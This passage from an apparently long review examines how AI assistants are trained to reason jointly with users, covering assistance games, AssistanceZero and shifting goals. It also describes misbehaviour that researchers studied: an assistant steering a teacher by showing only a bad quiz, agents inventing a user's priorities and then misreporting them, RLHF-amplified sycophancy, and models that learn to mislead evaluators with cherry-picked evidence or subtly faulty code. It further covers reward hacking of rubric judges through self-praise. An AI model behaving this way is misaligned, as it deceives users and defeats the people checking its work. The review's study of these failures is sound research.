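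Participants did surprisingly badly, given that they could see the existing label, which was right 84.7% of the time across the whole dataset. If the conversations in the study were typical, anyone who copied the label would have beaten the average ComplLLM user by more than 20 percentage points. Perhaps participants had their own idea of what counts as toxic and gave the label little weight. This is another case in which better explanations improved people's decisions, but people still did worse than if they had followed a source available to them.

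ComplLLM also assumes that the recommendation stays the same while the model looks for information missing from it. Guo and colleagues point out that this fails when a person forms a judgement first and then consults the AI, because each finding may change what the person believes and so what would be useful to hear next. The same is true at every turn of joint reasoning. Once Dr. Di accepts that Ty's diagrams are correct, repeating this has no value, but the fact that "reaction" has an everyday meaning may start to matter. An assistant would have to keep recalculating complementary value as its estimate of what she knows changes, and Guo and colleagues leave that to future work.

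## Revising goals without steering the user

Most of the rewards described so far depend on a goal fixed before the conversation began, such as a reference article or a correct diagnosis. In ordinary use, the assistant has to work out the goal from what the user says and does. An *assistance game* models this situation mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that represents the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

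The robot aims to satisfy the person's wants without adopting them as its own. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn to make coffee but should not want any itself. Both benefit when the robot knows what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without a separate reward for doing so.

### Why uncertainty makes an assistant ask and defer

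In an example with invented numbers, Lev is about to send Dr. Di's pupils some reading for Friday. It estimates a 60% chance that she wants a lesson on momentum and a 40% chance that she wants to return to Newton's third law. The right reading is worth 1, the wrong reading −1 and no reading 0. Lev can send the momentum reading at once, ask her first (which subtracts 0.1 for her time), or show her the message and let her cancel it.

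| | Lev is 60% sure | Lev is 100% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Send at once | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ask first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Let her cancel it | 0.60 | 1.00 |

At 60%, asking and deferring are both much better than acting alone. At 100%, Lev expects to gain nothing from either, even if it is wrong about what she wants.

The value of deferring also depends on Dr. Di's judgement. Suppose she makes the wrong call on one message in ten, by cancelling a good one or approving a bad one. If *p* is the chance that Lev has chosen correctly, letting her cancel is worth *p* − 0.1 and sending at once is worth 2*p* − 1, so Lev does better without her approval when *p* is above 0.9. An overconfident assistant will therefore stop consulting people too soon.

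The person may also need to act differently because the robot is watching. In another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each staple is worth 0.52 to the person and each paperclip 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.04. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

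Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by keeping track of only the current situation and its beliefs about θ. This simplifies the problem, but it remains hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game, in which the two players learn to get at least about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

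### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game is a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant sees only what the person builds. They share a score, gaining 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and losing 1 for each mistake.

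PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero, the new method, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. To simulate building, the program has to know what the person will do next and how many points each move will earn, and both depend on the hidden blueprint. A neural network therefore learns to predict the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each location. The program uses these probabilities to estimate the value of a move:

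expected reward = Σ P(θ | what has happened so far) × *R*(move, θ)

If there is an 80% chance that a plank belongs in a gap, placing it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance is 40%, placing it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better by waiting and watching.

The assistant trained with a simulated person based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight versions of this simulated person. Those that only maximised the score built much faster than people, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best versions combined imitation of real players with planning. The version they chose built 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that people managed.

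They then compared three assistants, each helping this simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a skilled human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

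AssistanceZero clearly did best, but the imitating assistant had only nine sessions to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with preference training, the method behind most chat assistants. That comparison would have required raters to judge single actions, more than half of which are just steps in some direction. The results therefore don't show that assistance games work better than preference training.

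Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a skilled human assistant, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a simulated person to infer what real people want, although AssistanceZero had no way to ask them.

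Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could train language models. Messages would be the moves, a written task would be the hidden goal, and an AI judge that knew the task would score the result. They expect such a model to ask clarifying questions and to have less incentive to deceive the user, since the judge would not be fooled. They have not tested this, but CollabLLM and the picture task of M R and colleagues share much of the design, including a fixed goal that the assistant cannot see.

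### Three changes of goal that look alike

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as fixed, but Dr. Di's goal changes when a surprising quiz leads her to tell Lev to drop momentum and go back to the third law. Jain calls for models of joint reasoning that can represent such a change, because existing models mostly assume that the goal comes from outside and stays the same.

She could have come to give this instruction in three ways. She may have realized that she had always cared most about whether her pupils understood forces, and that Friday's deadline was a poor description of that aim. Or she may have actually put the schedule first, then changed her mind for a good reason when the quiz convinced her that this was a mistake. Or Lev may have steered her by bringing up the bad quiz every morning and never mentioning two good ones, because Lev gets higher scores for lessons on the third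 law.

Lev should follow her new goal in the first two cases and should not have produced the third. But the transcript might look much the same in all three, and Lev may have said nothing false. It would help to know whether she would have made the same decision if she had seen all three quizzes and known why Lev showed her only one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction about shifts in people's moral judgements, arguing that developers have to understand what caused a shift before they can decide whether an AI should follow it.

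Current tests of changing goals mostly leave this problem out. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated customers scripted to move from one request to another, such as from checking bank transactions to disputing one. An agent "recovered" from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and did not transfer the customer to a human. On airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered 92.2% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.6%. Yet Claude scored highest on the tasks themselves, with 69.9% against GPT-4o's 59.5%, so acknowledging a new goal is a poor guide to whether the agent achieves it.

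In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during website tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks with an added requirement, compared with 13% when it never received the addition. The comparison doesn't show how much the interruption hurt performance, because no agent received the complete request at the start.

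Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, but the more lasting problem is what the studies measure. Zou and colleagues wrote each interruption so that it and the opening request together made up the original task. The user's goal therefore never changed, and the agent only learned the full goal late. Rana and colleagues fixed the sequence of goals in advance, so nothing the agent found could give the customer a reason to change it. The simulated users that Phan and colleagues trained an agent against can add requirements late, but they have the same limitation.

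### Which goal should score the outcome

If a goal can change during a conversation, a developer has to decide whether to score the result by the earlier goal or the later one. The following example again uses invented numbers. Lev has three options, and each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1.

| What Lev does | Scored by Dr. Di's goal at the start | Scored by her goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
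| Hides the quiz and helps her cover momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shows her the quiz, and she returns to the third law | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Persuades her that finished worksheets are what matters | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Lev scores highest on the earlier goal by hiding the quiz from the user, and on the later goal by talking her into one that is easy to meet. Showing her the quiz doesn't earn the highest score in either case, because repairing a misunderstanding is harder than handing out worksheets.

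Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. In their model, θ can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does. The total score for a series of actions is then

Σ *R*(action at step *t*, θ)

and the developer has to choose which θ to use: the first one (θ₀), the last one, or the one the person holds at each step (θₜ).

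In one of their examples, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer, and the first one he sees makes him a believer. If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, the first theory subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so the total is positive from the third theory onwards. If it scores by his final preferences, the total is positive from the first. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him only if he starts as a non-believer. If he was already a believer when the AI learned what he wanted, it will keep him one, and draw him back if he stops believing.

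An AI that scores outcomes by a user's initial preferences can even push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that scores by his original ambition gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however much he comes to dislike it.

Rewarding an assistant only for short-term results removes its incentive to persuade users gradually, but not its incentive to use tactics like clickbait, which work immediately and lose the reader's trust only later.

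Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. The rule would also stop Lev from showing Dr. Di the quiz if she would otherwise have covered momentum on time, because the change would be a loss according to her earlier goal.

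Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same table of rewards can represent harmful or welcome influence. The table could be identical if Bob had come to love a subject he was reluctant to study, rather than conspiracy theories. A scoring rule that uses only what people want before and after therefore can't reliably distinguish education from manipulation. It also needs to account for how the change came about. This is hard in their model because θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so learning a fact and falling for a trick are both just changes in θ.

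### Limits on how far an assistant may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, answer that some influence is unavoidable and often good, so developers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They treat what a person believes separately from what the person wants, and they propose several constraints on the assistant. One caps the change in preferences:

Δₜ = *d*( average θₜ with the assistant, average θₜ under a baseline )

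Here *d* measures distance. Δₜ must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of all the Δₜ must stay below another.

What counts as influence depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an assistant that does nothing, showing Dr. Di the quiz counts as a large and sudden influence, while hiding it counts as none. If the baseline is an honest colleague who would have shown her the quiz, the reverse is true. The second baseline seems much better for joint reasoning, and Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational assistants with human tutors. But someone then has to specify what a good colleague would do, which is most of the original problem.

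A second constraint is that the person would still endorse the outcome at the end. This doesn't protect Bob, who would endorse it once he believed the conspiracy theories, or Dr. Di, who would endorse it if Lev had won her over to worksheets. Under a third, the assistant must not make the person's factual errors worse. This protects Bob, but it allows Lev to hide the quiz, because doing so would leave Dr. Di's mistaken view of her class unchanged. The constraints work better together, but hiding the quiz still passes all three if the baseline is doing nothing and she never finds out.

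Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch. They report no experiment and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations, whose values also shift as circumstances and generations change.

### Bounded inferences, records and consent

Jain proposes more practical safeguards, also untested. The first is a set of limits on which goals an assistant may infer. An experiment in *CAVEAT* (2026) shows why an assistant might need them. Shopping agents were asked for a laptop that was light and long-lasting, with equal weight on each quality. In 45 of 50 runs with one word order and 41 of 50 with the other, the agents bought the laptop that was best on the quality mentioned first, among those they had inspected. They then explained that the user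 wanted to prioritise that quality, although they had invented this priority from the order of the words. A simple limit would forbid an assistant from ranking two aims unless the user has done so.

A developer could also monitor an assistant for gradual changes in its advice. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) sets out criteria for comparing each reply with the assistant's first, to judge whether the advice has shifted from the user's long-term goal towards a conflicting immediate preference. This could catch an assistant that gives in to its user. But the criteria treat the long-term goal as fixed, so they might also flag an assistant that rightly follows a user who has revised that goal.

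Jain's second safeguard is a record of where each inferred goal came from. One entry might show that Lev inferred Dr. Di prefers pupils to discover things for themselves because she rejected three recommendations for drill exercises. She may have rejected them because the class had no time, and the record lets her see and correct the weak inference. To expose steering, the record would also have to include who first suggested a change and what evidence she saw, such as "Lev proposed dropping momentum after showing one quiz out of three".

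The third is consent, meaning that Lev would propose a change to the shared map of causes and goals, and Dr. Di would confirm or reject it. CogInstrument, the planning assistant with an editable graph, already works this way for large changes, but its small study did not test whether asking for consent prevents steering the user.

Consent is probably the weakest of the three safeguards on its own, because someone the assistant has already persuaded will usually agree to the change. Frequent requests for approval could also become routine and make people less careful, as the clarifying questions did in Zheng and colleagues' study. The assistant should therefore probably ask Dr. Di only about changes that affect what she is trying to achieve, and show her the record, including the two good quizzes, before she answers.

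## How an assistant can earn the reward without helping

Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including behaviour the developer never wanted. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model's score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Joint reasoning is especially vulnerable to this because a developer can easily measure whether the user is pleased or whether the assistant asked a question, but not whether the user and assistant now understand the problem better.

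### How a mild preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong habit. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and raters compare a reply that agrees with it and a reply that corrects it. The reward model learns scores *r* whose difference matches the raters' choices:

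log( share who choose agreement / share who choose correction ) = *r*(agree) − *r*(correct)

If 60% choose the agreeing reply, the difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is then proportional to

original probability × exp(β*r*)

where a larger β means stronger training. Every unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows the effect on a model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before training.

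| Strength of training (β) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false belief | 30% | 39% | 49% | 76% |

A model that almost never agreed at first changes much less. If it starts at 1%, it reaches only 7% at the same β of 5.

The reward doesn't always favour agreement when most raters prefer it on most pairs of replies, because the reward depends on the average of the log-odds. If raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs but prefer correction by 95 to 5 on a tenth, the reward favours correction.

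Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a wrong answer suggested by the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When a program picked the highest-scoring of several replies, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

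Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since someone with a misconception may prefer the reply that repeats it. The obvious way to reward joint reasoning, asking users to rate their own conversations, has this flaw. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of excessive sycophancy. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

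The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a λ of 0.41 cancels the raters' bias and brings the model back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty does not lower agreement below the original 30%. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, and when the baker blames the new flour, nobody yet knows whether that belief is false.

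### What agreement does to people's judgement

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested 557 people on a puzzle that resembles a search for causes. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and could revise the guess after each of two more sequences from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but can learn from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong.

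| How the assistant chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the person's guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The ordinary assistant also raised people's confidence about as much as assistants explicitly told to be sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become surer of a wrong guess if they mistook such examples for a fair sample. An assistant that showed the baker only mornings with both new flour and flat loaves would have the same effect without saying anything false.

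Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Chatting still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 experts, 82.3% had predicted that chatting would drive people apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than not chatting.

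The two experiments are compatible because a sycophantic assistant that knows something useful can be better than no assistant and still much worse than an honest one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with an unbiased source of examples.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic assistant or a non-sycophantic one. Those who had the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, so a reward based on their ratings would reinforce replies that made their judgement worse.

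### Persuasion that passes for correctness

Even raters who want the truth can reward wrong answers if they cannot check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reward for answers came from models of human ratings. The researchers had noticed that people checking programs mostly try a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest.

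People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong results people approved, before training | After training | Rise in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, ratings of general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
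| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models barely became more accurate. The first model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and consistent arguments. The second model learned to write tangled programs with faults that simple tests missed. The checkers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazy. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did little better than chance here, although it finds deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly.

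Joint reasoning should make this worse because it requires the assistant to give reasons. If the reward depends on the baker's approval, the assistant earns as much by arguing more persuasively for the cold kitchen as by finding better evidence for it.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. HD-RL's advantage over preference training supports the same conclusion. But both projects had an answer key, which open-ended work lacks. For such work, many later projects have used an AI judge with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet.

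### AI judges that reward the look of collaboration

An AI judge can more easily check whether a reply contains a question, a hedge or an explanation than whether it helped the user. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using a strong AI judge and a rubric for each question. Three other leading models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't have it.

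On seven-point scales, the model's answers after training were more complete (by 1.07 points) but less correct (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid, so adding material earned more reward than leaving out mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this explains the change, but they have not tested it by changing the rubrics.

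A rubric for collaboration could easily have the same imbalance. Its author can list "asks about the user's aim" and "states its uncertainty", but can hardly list every way a question can waste the user's time. For example, the judge that Acikgoz and colleagues used gave no credit to replies without a question. CollabLLM, whose reward included an AI judge's score for engagement, learned to ask more needless questions, though other parts of its reward may have contributed.

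Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect by planting a known bias in a judge:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the reply praises itself, otherwise 0)

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model trained with the bonus had learned to praise its own answers at the expense of their content. Wang and colleagues found no such hacking in two of the eight combinations of bias and task they tried.

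The model found some biases sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise only at around step 478. Early in training, replies with the favoured words tended to be slightly better than average, and self-praising replies tended to be worse. A bias therefore seems easier to discover when the replies it rewards also tend to be better. Clarifying questions probably accompany real help more often than self-praise does, so a judge's bias towards them might be among the first things a model exploits.

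*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a model to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using an AI judge to score how well each line matched what a person had really said. The judge's scores rose throughout training. But when two human annotators compared the trained model's lines with the real ones, they never chose the model's, although they had chosen the untrained model's 36.5% of the time. The trained model's lines had become wordy and over-accommodating, with many needless affirmations. Because the model was imitating people, the result is a warning about simulated users as much as about assistants.

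Hedging can lower or raise the reward, depending on the scorer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), an AI judge read job interviews with identical technical content and credited 7 of 11 confident versions with at least basic competence, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that had the opposite effect. This reward counted surface features such as citations and length. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the model's replies averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. The model's answers became more non-committal, and the share of them in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. A calibration reward would measure whether the doubt was justified, but neither of these scorers did.

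A better judge helps up to a point. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the medical model newly met at each stage of training, according to its judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three reference models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But the model trained with the stronger judge still lost 78.4% of the comparisons made without a rubric, because the criteria left too much out, even though the judge applied them well.

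Gandhi and colleagues solved their version of the problem by dropping the judge and training the model to assign a higher probability to the real human reply. With private reasoning before each line, this raised the model's win rate in comparisons to 49.75%, almost the 50% that a perfect imitation would get. But the method needs a human reply to imitate, and in joint reasoning there mostly isn't one.

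### Friction that people mark down

An assistant that objects makes the user do more work right away, and it gets no thanks for the mistake it prevents because the mistake never happens. Medicine and aviation have long used *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied the idea to decisions made with AI help. Its forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing people an explanation did, but the designs that reduced it the most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited disproportionately.

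*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies such designs to writing with an AI. According to its review of earlier work, too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse, so a low rating is sometimes deserved.

With language models, the friction can come from the assistant's own replies. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They told one version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Another version had no special instructions.

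| Average rating out of 5 | Told to judge on the merits | No special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the first version and 3.6% with the second. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from the same assistants, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. Because of this, and because the policy questions had no right answers, neither study shows whether people would give lower ratings to friction that visibly helped them.

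The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closer to that. They asked 24 novices to repair two machine-learning programs with planted faults. One chatbot endorsed users' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but both were designed to sound equally warm. In exchanges that involved a misconception, people relied on unhelpful advice 47.4% of the time with the endorsing chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. Their programs also ended up worse with the endorsing chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

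This suggests that an assistant could partly solve the problem by keeping its objections but making them friendly. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and substance together, and they acknowledge that either could explain the low ratings. Users may also not want flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful than the ordinary one. But 24 people are too few to settle the matter. And if users rate a helpful and a misleading assistant equally, training on their satisfaction will neither discourage friction nor teach the assistant to use it well.

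### Explanations aimed at a chosen decision

A developer can use a model of how people make decisions to lead them to wrong decisions as well as right ones. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recorded how people used an AI's recommendations and explanations, fitted models to that behaviour, and then altered the explanations to produce the decisions they wanted. Explanations altered to encourage correct decisions significantly improved people's performance in most of the tasks. Using the same behaviour models to encourage biased decisions increased people's bias against a protected group and made their decisions significantly less fair.

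The explanations here highlighted the features that mattered to a prediction, or did something similar, and did not come from a chat assistant. HD-RL does the equivalent with sentences, so there is little reason to think that putting explanations into words protects people.

Adjusting the behaviour model cannot remove this danger, because the helpful and harmful versions both need an accurate forecast of how people react. The safeguard has to address which decisions the training rewards. An auditor could ask to see those decisions, and could compare people's final decisions across groups, as Li and Yin did, since average accuracy alone might hide harm to a small group. This safeguard is only a suggestion, and it works only if the developer gives the auditor access.

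### Four checks, their costs and their gaps

A developer can score advice later, by whether the baker's loaves rise, instead of asking the baker whether the advice was good. The nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' test with true correctness as the reward, although their answer key was available immediately. Real outcomes take time and depend on much besides the advice. If warmer weather makes the loaves rise, an assistant that wrongly blamed the flour still gets the reward. To separate help from luck, a developer would need many cases and ideally a group that got no advice. A good outcome also doesn't show that the baker understands why the bread failed.

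The easiest check to add is grading by a judge not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same replies. If one judge is just more generous, the two score curves run in parallel. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. Suh and colleagues did not include this check when they tested their assistants with unfamiliar simulated users.

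However, the second judge can share the first one's weaknesses. On the instruction-following tasks, the bonus for self-praise cut the score of Wang and colleagues' model from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions. But the same model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a different AI judge, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Changing the judge's instructions as well as the judge may help, since removing the rubric reversed the verdict in Mahmoud and colleagues' results.

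A tester can script a user who insists on a wrong answer and count how often the assistant gives in. Naveed and Fain did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The version told to judge on the merits ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user almost no matter what. Without pressure, all of them scored between 53% and 55% on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions had changed how readily they gave in rather than their general knowledge.

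Such tests are cheap and exact, but a merely stubborn assistant would pass them. The tester should therefore also script users who are right and give a good reason, and calculate

how often the assistant changes its answer when the user is right − how often it does so when the user is wrong

An assistant scores 0 if it always gives in or never gives in. It scores 0.8 if it changes its answer 90% of the time when given good reasons and 10% of the time when given bad ones.

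One test of this kind is also not enough, because sycophancy takes several forms. The ordinary version resisted wrong answers far better than the most agreeable version, but it softened its feedback at least as often as that version when users said they liked a piece of work. When nobody knows the right answer, the tester can describe the same quarrel to the assistant from each side. The ordinary version told both parties they were not at fault in 24.6% of 1,591 quarrels, and the most agreeable version did so in 62.7%.

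**Testing the user without the assistant.** If joint reasoning has improved the baker's understanding, the baker should handle the next batch of flat loaves better without the assistant. Research on this kind of testing is most advanced in tutoring. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review, concludes that AI tutors can improve learning, but that fluent dialogue and high ratings for teaching quality don't establish that they have. It distinguishes performance during the lesson from learning, retention and transfer to new problems. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), which draws on 10,000 student submissions, adds that sound feedback doesn't help students who don't engage with it.

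Bo and colleagues used a small version of this check. They quizzed their novices before and after each task and found that people who had worked with the endorsing chatbot corrected fewer of their misconceptions, although satisfaction ratings had shown no difference. But the check needs people who will come back, new problems of equal difficulty, and a comparison group. It also suits only some uses. The tenant who wants a letter about the boiler may not want to learn how to write one, and judging the assistant by the tenant's writing would penalise a good division of labour.

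An assistant could still pass all four checks while steering its user, as when Lev shows Dr. Di only the bad quiz and leaves out the two good ones. Her pupils may well do better on the third law afterwards, and she may teach it well without Lev. A second judge who reads the transcript will not see the two good quizzes, so a tester would have to compare what Lev had seen with what it showed her.

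## What happens when people make real decisions with such assistants

Training Lev would be worthwhile only if it helped teachers like Dr. Di make better decisions than they would with the untrained model. A convincing test would have real people make decisions that matter to them, since they otherwise have little reason to supply details, check a recommendation or argue with it. Researchers would compare the trained assistant with the same model before training, because otherwise any benefit might come from a better model or from having any AI at all. They would also measure how the decisions turned out, because people's ratings of a conversation are a poor guide to that.

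None of the studies discussed here meets all four conditions. CollabLLM's participants rated their own documents, and Suh and colleagues' participants chose between replies. HD-RL made people's decisions more accurate than the untrained model did, but visitors to its website lost nothing if they misjudged who wrote a Reddit post. M R and colleagues also measured their results objectively, but nobody in their study needed the pictures.

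Studies of investments, diagnoses and schoolwork come closer to decisions that matter, but in most of them the researchers prompted an existing model or designed an interface around it rather than training the assistant to collaborate. Such studies can show whether people benefit from a collaborative assistant, but not whether training reliably produces one.

### Investing with an assistant that comments on the user's plan

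*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of helping people invest. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, with no special training, inside a simulated trading site. They differed in their prompts and interface.

When the user pressed a button, RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI first asked for the user's plan and the reasons for it, then returned the same text with its comments added in bold. It was prompted to point out blind spots, such as overlap between the chosen funds, and to avoid recommending particular funds. Each assistant responded only once, so there was no real conversation, but ExtendAI did build on the user's reasoning rather than replace it.

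The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose among 31 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). They invested imaginary money for an invented client, a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio. They did this once without help and then once with each assistant, in random order. The researchers made up the later prices.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
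|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
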